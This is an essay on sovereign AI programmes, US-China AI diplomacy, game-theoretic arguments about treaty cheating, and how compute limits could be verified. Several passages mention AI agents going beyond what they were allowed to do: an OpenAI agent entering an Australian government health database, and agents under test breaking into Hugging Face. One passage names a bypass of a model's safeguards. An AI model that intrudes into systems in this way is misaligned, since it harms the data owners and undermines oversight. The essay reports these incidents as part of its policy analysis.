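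India is also trying to enter chip production. In February 2026 the head of the American company Micron said it would open a $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat, according to Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026). Micron makes memory, which AI systems use in large amounts, but not the processors that train models.

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete to build national AI models with public support, and it planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews. This partly answers a common complaint about national champions, that a company sure of state money has little reason to improve. South Korea also has a strong position in chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory that Nvidia's processors require.

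The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest in AI. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi has released open-weight models called Falcon since 2023, and the Emirati company G42 is working with OpenAI and other American firms on a very large data centre campus. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both countries needed American permission to buy AI chips, and G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment to keep its American partners.

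None of these countries had a model at the frontier by late 2026. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying in February that frontier development happens only in the United States "and a little bit in China". But some of the programmes can succeed without reaching the frontier. A model that handles Tamil or Korean well can be worth having even if it is poor at advanced mathematics, and the Gulf states may do well just by renting out computing power.

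### The American offer

The Trump administration has its own version of sovereign AI. In the New Delhi speech where he rejected global governance, Kratsios also told governments to pursue "a sovereign AI capability for your country now". He advised them to adopt the best components available, which in his view are American, while their national champions worked on their own.

The main vehicle is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. It works roughly like this:

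1. American companies propose a package for foreign buyers. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, listed chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming.
2. The government chooses packages to support and can help to pay for them with loans, guarantees, equity and insurance against political risk.
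3. Under the National Champions Initiative, announced in February 2026, the Commerce Department adds the buyer's own leading AI companies to the package, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

A package for India might therefore combine Nvidia chips and an American cloud service with an Indian company's language model. The financing is based on a lesson from telephone networks. Kratsios recalled that heavily subsidised Chinese equipment beat more expensive Western equipment even where governments doubted that they could trust it, according to Decode39's *White House’s Kratsios urges allies to align on trusted AI stack*.

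By July 2026 the US AI export programme had received 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). This reflects how many companies want government help and does not show that any foreign country has gained control of its AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

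American diplomats make a similar offer through Pax Silica, a non-binding supply-chain group that Washington launched in 2025 to cover AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. At its June 2026 summit, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced a platform to help AI supply-chain goods move between members, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

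At the summit, Helberg, the State Department official in charge, criticised governments that want to control every layer within their own borders. According to IANS, he proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, and said the real measure of sovereignty was the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs. This is a much easier test than control, because a country could pass it with one excellent laboratory even if a foreign government could switch off the AI in its hospitals.

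### Eighteen days in June

Critics say that sovereignty built on American technology is really dependence. The US government had given them their best evidence two weeks before Helberg spoke.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest models. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

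Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called the legal basis unsettled. The government relied on export law, but a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server does not take the software out of the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. In his 2025 speech, Kratsios had told Asian and Pacific governments that American habits, including "endless lawsuits", would protect their sovereignty. The first lawsuit came after 11 days, a long wait for a hospital or a power company.

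Allied governments were alarmed by the US export controls on Anthropic. The European Commission warned that they "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thought the immediate damage was small, because OpenAI's comparable model was still available and few European public services relied on Anthropic's best models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* said that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

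The administration answers the charge of dependence by arguing that no country is self-sufficient. Kratsios called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country", and he is right, since even the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get its best chips. He also warned that countries that wait until they can build everything will fall behind in using AI, which is a real disadvantage.

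A country can depend on a product without depending on any one seller. A country that imports oil from ten others can lose one supplier and carry on. For AI, avoiding dependence on one seller means being able to switch to another model or another kind of chip at short notice. Kratsios's promise about American data centres, "They build it; it's yours", is fairly accurate for buildings, delivered chips and open-weight models, but it does not apply to the strongest models, which their American owners keep on servers they control.

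Washington has also discouraged countries from keeping a second supplier. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States did not seek to lock customers in. Six months later the State Department drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, saying they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had joined both. It was unclear when officials would send the letter. Washington has a reasonable motive, since members of Pax Silica are supposed to coordinate export controls, but a country that complied would have fewer alternatives the next time an American model became unavailable.

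The offer would be more convincing if the United States limited its power to cut customers off. Rasser proposed a security review agency, set up by law, that would impose proportionate remedies and eventually agree with allies to recognize each other's reviews. Foreign buyers could then at least predict what would trigger a shutdown.

### One national budget against $700 billion

Kratsios puts the 2026 spending of the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion, or about $1.9 billion a day. Nvidia's $10 billion of European investments equals just over five days of that spending, and the cost of Micron's plant in Gujarat equals about a day and a half.

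Germany illustrates how little a national government can do to match this spending. Shamir noted that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget. If Germany disbanded its armed forces and spent that budget on AI, it would have less than 18% of what the four companies planned to spend. Meta's models also still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so even spending as much as Meta does not guarantee a place at the frontier.

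A country that spends less can still get a capable model by waiting. If training costs fall about tenfold every two years, as Barnett's trends suggest, a country that spends R times less than the leaders reaches any given level of ability later by

lag in years = 2 × log₁₀(R)

| Yearly spending | R, against $700 billion | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 700 | 5.7 years |
| $10 billion | 70 | 3.7 years |
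| $125 billion | 5.6 | 1.5 years |

The formula assumes that everyone spends the same share on training, and it is probably too pessimistic. Much of the $700 billion pays for serving customers around the world, and a latecomer can copy published methods. DeepSeek came within months of the American leaders on much less money. A country can do better still by adapting an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

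Using an open-weight model is the most sensible choice for most governments. It gives them full control of a model that is good enough for a tax office or a school, and nobody can withdraw it. They would still depend on foreign companies to publish better versions, and the cheapest good ones are often Chinese. Governments that want to avoid relying on either the United States or China have to accept a worse model or pay far more.

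### What a champion cannot control

A government that controls the AI used in its country can decide where its citizens' data goes, when a model changes and what the model may do. It can enforce its own rules without a foreign company's cooperation. For a sovereigntist worried about censorship or copyright, this control is a better remedy than a UN process.

Sovereign AI does nothing about a dangerous model built elsewhere. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, an Australian model would not have kept it out. An engineered pandemic would reach countries with excellent sovereign AI as quickly as those with none. Good domestic AI can help with defence, particularly by finding flaws in software, but a lag matters a great deal in that work. According to Shamir, the EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos about two months after the company first shared it with American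 organisations for security work. A national model two years behind would leave a longer gap.

Successful national champions could also make frontier rules harder to agree on, because an agreement would have to cover more companies, each backed by a government that wants it to succeed. In November 2023, after Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. The final law still included some. The French government had good reasons to worry about burdening a young company, and Andreessen would have agreed. But a state that owns or promotes an AI developer is a less reliable judge of that developer's safety.

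A national champion can also help a country bargain. A country that can offer something to the leading companies, or do without them for a while, is in a better position to ask for early access or safety information. Shamir recommends hosting data centres for this reason. Computing power is scarce enough that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent it, so a company with much of its computing power in Europe would have something to lose if Washington cut Europe off.

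A reader of his essay replied that the June order worked because Anthropic obeyed the American government, not because of where its machines were. Europe "could host every node" of xAI's cluster, the reader wrote, and Americans would still control the switch. The reader is right about who would have control. Hosting would only give the Americans more to lose by cutting off access, and we can't tell from the June episode how much that matters. Shamir had expected access to return mainly because the order also locked out the foreign engineers on whom American laboratories rely.

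### Should middle powers pool their efforts?

Countries such as France, Japan, India, South Korea, Britain and Canada could achieve more by working together. Shamir suggested that these middle powers align how they test models and monitor incidents, invest in each other's companies and buy as a group. He also raised a more ambitious possibility, modelled on the Eurofighter Typhoon, the combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together.

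On the rough formula above, ten countries that each spent $1 billion a year on separate models would each be 5.7 years behind the frontier. Spending the same money on one model would cut the gap by two years, a substantial gain, but would still leave them 3.7 years behind. The reduction is the same for any ten equal budgets under this formula, because pooling them multiplies spending by ten.

The Typhoon is also a discouraging precedent in some ways. France left the project in 1985 to build its own fighter. The remaining partners need each other's agreement to export the aircraft, and Germany held up sales to Saudi Arabia for years, until 2024. A country that joined a shared AI programme so that the United States could not cut off its access might find that its partners could. But several partners with vetoes would be slower to cut anyone off than one president, and the countries would have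 chosen the arrangement.

Together, these countries seem to have more bargaining power than their budgets suggest. Chipmaking depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Shamir thinks the United States cannot indefinitely restrict its allies' access to models while relying on their components. Leicht is more doubtful. He told Perrigo that frontier AI can be developed without other countries, so nothing forces its developers to consult them. Shamir is right about the supply chain, but the countries with the most important parts of it also rely on American military protection, so Taiwan, for example, is very unlikely to withhold chips from the United States in a dispute over access to AI models.

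Testing AI models together costs countries less than building a joint AI champion, and it is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Britain controls no company that rivals OpenAI or Anthropic, yet its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. A group of countries could share the cost of such an institute and make access to their markets conditional on its tests. Companies would find it hard to refuse a group that included the EU, Japan and India, and no country would have to submit to the authority of a world body.

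However, market rules apply only to models that companies want to sell. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule about sales would not have applied to them. Middle powers can find out what happens inside an American or Chinese laboratory before a model's release only if that country's government orders or agrees to inspections.

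## Would China break any agreement?

No outsider can inspect a Chinese laboratory unless the Chinese government agrees, and many opponents of global governance think its agreement would be worth nothing. Their argument runs like this:

1. China gains more by racing ahead in AI than by holding back.
2. It would therefore sign a limit and break it in secret.
3. Other countries would not find out in time, or would do nothing if they did.
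4. So an agreement would hold back only the countries that keep their word.

People who agree on little else, including Aschenbrenner and Verdon, make versions of this argument. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI if it had to. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

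Vance was describing a pause that America took alone, in which China would have promised nothing. It is harder to judge whether China would break an agreement, because each side gets something from an agreement that it could lose by cheating.

### The payoffs

Suppose each government must choose whether to restrain its AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country.

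| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| The United States races | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the claim that China would cheat depends on the real situation resembling one.

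Now suppose that AI which nobody can control would also harm the country that built it, so that racing alone pays only 2. Against a rival that races, racing is still better. Against a rival that holds back, restraint is better, by 3 to 2. The choice now depends on p, the chance that the other side complies. Restraint pays 3p on average. Racing pays 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when

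3p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/2

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks this second version is closer to the truth. He told CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent a global nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

Bessent's view pulls the other way. He said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). Someone who believes that should score being left behind far below 0, and the amount of trust they need rises quickly:

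| Racing alone pays | Being left behind pays | Restraint is better if the other side's chance of complying is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | −10 | 92% |

Two people can agree about China's character and still disagree about a treaty, because one thinks runaway AI would hurt the winner and the other thinks coming second would be catastrophic. The danger of runaway AI would presumably lower the other payoffs too, but if a rival races, the choice depends on how much worse it is to hold back than to race as well.

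The example also assumes a single round. Suppose the two governments make the choice every year, and each responds to cheating by racing from then on. With the first set of numbers, a government that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating leaves it worse off unless it values next year at less than a third of this one. This deterrent works only if the other side notices the cheating, which is a separate problem. Aschenbrenner would answer that there may be no later rounds, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. His case against a treaty therefore relies on a forecast about how quickly AI will improve itself at least as much as on his beliefs about China.

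### China's record

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Xi made two promises that American sceptics still bring up. One was that China would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms, and Barack Obama promised the same. The security company FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), found that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge, and American officials had threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

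In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of its 2015 hacking agreement with the United States, though he accepted that attacks had dropped a great deal after 2015. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charge. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so Beijing may have felt it had little left to lose. The agreement also had no inspectors and specified no penalty for breaking it.

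Xi's other promise that day was that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, it had put missiles on them. In between, a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified, found no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over most of that sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling null and void and continued as before. Britain similarly says that the 2020 security law for Hong Kong broke the 1984 treaty on the territory's autonomy.

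Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Diplomat* in 2016 that great powers usually ignore international legal rulings against them. The United States walked out of a case that Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, lost, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. This is a fair response to the claim that China is unusual, but it does not help anyone decide whether to trust a great power.

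China's trade record is more mixed. It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and generally changes the rule at issue when it loses a case there. The law professor Timothy Webster called some of this "paper compliance", because markets in sensitive industries stayed closed afterwards. For example, the United States won a case about card payments in 2012, but no American card network began processing payments in yuan until 2020. In the trade deal that Trump signed that year, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought none of the extra. The pandemic was partly to blame, and the target was probably never realistic.

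Private firms in China broke the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, apparently for profit, and the state acted after foreigners published the evidence. The treaty required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising again since about 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (Rigby et al., 2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese officials then inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

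China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the treaty banning such tests two months later. It has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a small secret test in June 2020. China denied this, and the organisation that monitors the ban said its sensors had not detected anything consistent with a test explosion. China has also accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

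The cases are few and varied, but China has kept its word best when it gave up little by doing so or when foreigners could measure its actions. Its record is worst on territory, which it regards as nobody else's business, and on hacking, which is profitable and easy to deny. A limit on frontier AI would resemble the hacking pledge more than the test ban. That is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on trust, but less of one if the treaty lets other countries measure compliance.

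### Copying American models

The newest accusation of bad faith concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than working out how to build the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic made a similar complaint in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

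Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard, since American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The fake accounts are much harder to defend than distillation itself, which no law forbids, although the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

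This is indirect evidence about treaties, because the companies broke a private seller's terms and Beijing had never promised to stop them. But Beijing took their side, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it would police the same companies under a treaty. A country might also use distillation to get around a treaty, keeping to a limit on the size of training runs but catching up by copying a model that someone else had already trained.

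Distillation also weakens the claim that China would gain by racing alone. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, and a pause in the United States would slow them down too by leaving them with nothing new to copy, whether or not their government kept its promise.

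### What China says and what it requires at home

Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits. At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The same day, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

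Remarks about human control are easy to make, so China's domestic rules are better evidence. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. A technical standard from 2024 required models to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse. Much of this is censorship, since the forbidden content includes anything that undermines the socialist system. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese laboratory testing agents as OpenAI did. A government safety framework from 2025 warns about loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

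The Communist Party therefore has reason to fear machines it cannot control, and its officials can stop a release. A treaty would need both. But the same power would make cheating easier, because the government could also order companies to break a limit, and China has no free press or opposition party to expose this.

China may also have a good-faith objection to a limit. It refuses to join the United States and Russia in talks on capping nuclear weapons because it sees little reason to limit itself first when it has roughly 600 warheads and the United States has about 3,700. A cap on AI training would similarly keep Chinese companies behind American ones. A sceptic would add that China might sign such a cap anyway, to slow the Americans while it caught up.

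### The agreements of 2026

The United States and China first agreed to talk about AI in 2023, under Biden. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi confirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments went further and agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their nearly identical announcements side by side. The next exchange is due in November. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

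The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Since the two governments give different accounts of the name, they may well disagree about what counts as an incident, which the White House did not define. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

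Even the channel's existence is a little uncertain. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV News by early October that he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

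Many people have compared the AI incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline had no enforcement terms and hardly needed any, because neither side gained by missing a warning. Similarly, a country that hears early about a runaway AI agent can protect itself, and the country that sends the warning gives up some pride and perhaps some information about its systems.

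A government that had agreed to report incidents would be tempted to say nothing. China's worst precedent is its handling of Covid-19. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The Associated Press found that in January 2020 Chinese authorities held back the virus's genetic sequence for more than a week after government laboratories had decoded it. China has also cut off contact to show displeasure. Its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could cut off contact again during a dispute over Taiwan, when a channel for reporting incidents would matter most.

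The American side is weak in a different way, because its government may not know what its companies know. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian health database in June, and the company apologised publicly on 28 September.

In the speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

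Bessent first described this promise as keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as not starting any "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first version but might well comply with the second.

The Chinese account gives even less detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for coordination on AI safety and for human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Chinese state television acknowledges the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, so Beijing is sometimes willing to publicise a promise of this kind. In February 2026, neither government signed a declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain. Either both governments have since changed their minds, or the Shenzhen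 promise was easier to make because it is vaguer.

Human involvement may also achieve less than it seems to. CCTV News recounted a CNN report from September about an American patrol on the high seas, in which humans made every decision but nearly acted on an AI error. An analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the military was preparing to board when an officer looked more closely and found that AI had helped to write the intelligence report.

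Neither government has published enforcement terms for the September or the November agreement. The two agreements are so far a weak test of whether China breaks its word, because they contain almost nothing specific enough to break. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A shared definition of an incident, or a Chinese text of the military promise, would make the agreements a better test.

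### Would Washington keep its side?

Chinese officials have their own reasons for distrust. In 2018 Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran, which China had also signed, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. When a WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, Washington appealed to that body, so the ruling never took effect. American rules on which chips China may buy have changed direction several times in two years.

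On AI, American officials say more openly than Chinese ones that they intend to win. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, though he insisted that the competition would not affect the military promise. A Chinese official reading these statements could easily conclude that the United States would race under any agreement.

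The United States and China would probably defect in different ways. The United States tends to leave agreements openly, often because a new president dislikes what the last one signed. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would also have employees who could tell a reporter or Congress. China more often stays in an agreement and evades it. An open departure does less damage because the other side knows it is free to race again, but the prospect of one gives Beijing little reason to accept a limit that might last only until the next election.

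Distrust can also produce the result each side fears. In the version of the game where each side holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to comply, suppose Beijing puts the chance that America will keep a deal at 40%. China will then race even if it would have preferred to comply, and Washington will take this as proof that China always meant to cheat. An agreement that expired before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would at least require Beijing to trust only one president.

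## Could cheating be detected?

A government that can check on its rival has less need to trust it. Take the example in which cheating pays 4 and compliance pays 3, and suppose that a government caught cheating loses 2, through sanctions for instance. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average

4 − 2d

which falls to 3 when d reaches one half. Above that, the government does better by complying. In general, the threshold is the extra gain from cheating divided by the cost of getting caught:

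| Cheating pays | Compliance pays | Getting caught costs | Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 13 | 3 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

Verification can therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating if the penalty is credible. The last row roughly matches Aschenbrenner's view of AI. If a secret lead is worth that much, inspections cannot deter cheating unless the penalty is also enormous.

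Combining weak methods also raises the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 25% chance of finding a secret project, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. A single method with a 6% chance each month would reach 52% over a year if each month's chance were independent. But a method that misses a site in January may keep missing it for the same reason, and detection has to come before the cheating has succeeded.

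### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Sceptics have a good historical case in the Soviet Union. It helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors, and ran the largest germ weapons programme ever known after the convention took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

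Little changed afterwards. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA staff regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, to check the material Iraq had declared. During the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

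This time the IAEA changed its rules. It began to swab surfaces for traces of undeclared nuclear material and to use satellite images and intelligence from member states. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more of its activities and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

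The new methods worked almost at once. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that its account of its plutonium was false. North Korea then refused the inspections the agency asked for, eventually left the treaty and, 14 years after inspectors had caught it, tested a bomb. The penalty failed because North Korea was willing to bear it.

A treaty between the United States and China would have a similar weakness, because each could veto Security Council sanctions against itself. The other side would have to impose the penalty, by racing again or by cutting off trade.

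### Counting and finding the chips

Verifying compliance with a treaty that limited the training of frontier models would require knowing how much compute each state has, where it is and what the state uses it for. Compute is easier to count than code or data because few companies can make advanced chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory, and could halt production if tracking failed.

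Chips that companies have already sold are more of a problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, about 5% of the total. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

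The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, published Plan A in July 2026, proposing a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. The project estimated, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, assuming competent American enforcement. A reader quotes this estimate in a comment on the post *Additional research for Plan A*. In the post, a member of the project says that the team's intuitions differed and that its uncertainty remains substantial.

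Whether 1% matters depends on whether the treaty slows open research or halts it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible under Plan A, which lets open research continue more slowly. Under a complete halt, the open projects would stop advancing, and even a small secret one would eventually pass them.

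Satellites are good at finding big sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers concluded that 110,000 Nvidia processors were running at one site. Satellite images showed that the gas turbines looked connected and little construction remained, and some posts by Elon Musk helped with the estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. In one small test, software that searched public satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings and use about as much electricity.

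Data centres also far outnumber nuclear sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. The IAEA oversees roughly 1,300 nuclear sites, so an agency of similar size could cover the large data centres but not the small ones.

Cheating gets harder to detect as the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If the computation needed halves every nine months, as in the estimate Barnett used, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in about two and a half years. Satellites would then have trouble finding the site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, so it has to rely on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think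 the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail as the threshold drops. Even today, they do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, or from a chatbot answering customers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, judged several kinds of agreement as they stood and after five years of serious effort:

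| Agreement | Verifiable if implemented in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates are fairly cautious because Harack and colleagues assumed that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could train a model across many small sites, and that armies and spy agencies would want to keep their own uses secret. By their reckoning, the two agreements that Trump and Xi made in 2026, on incidents and on military decisions, are among the kinds that are hardest to verify.

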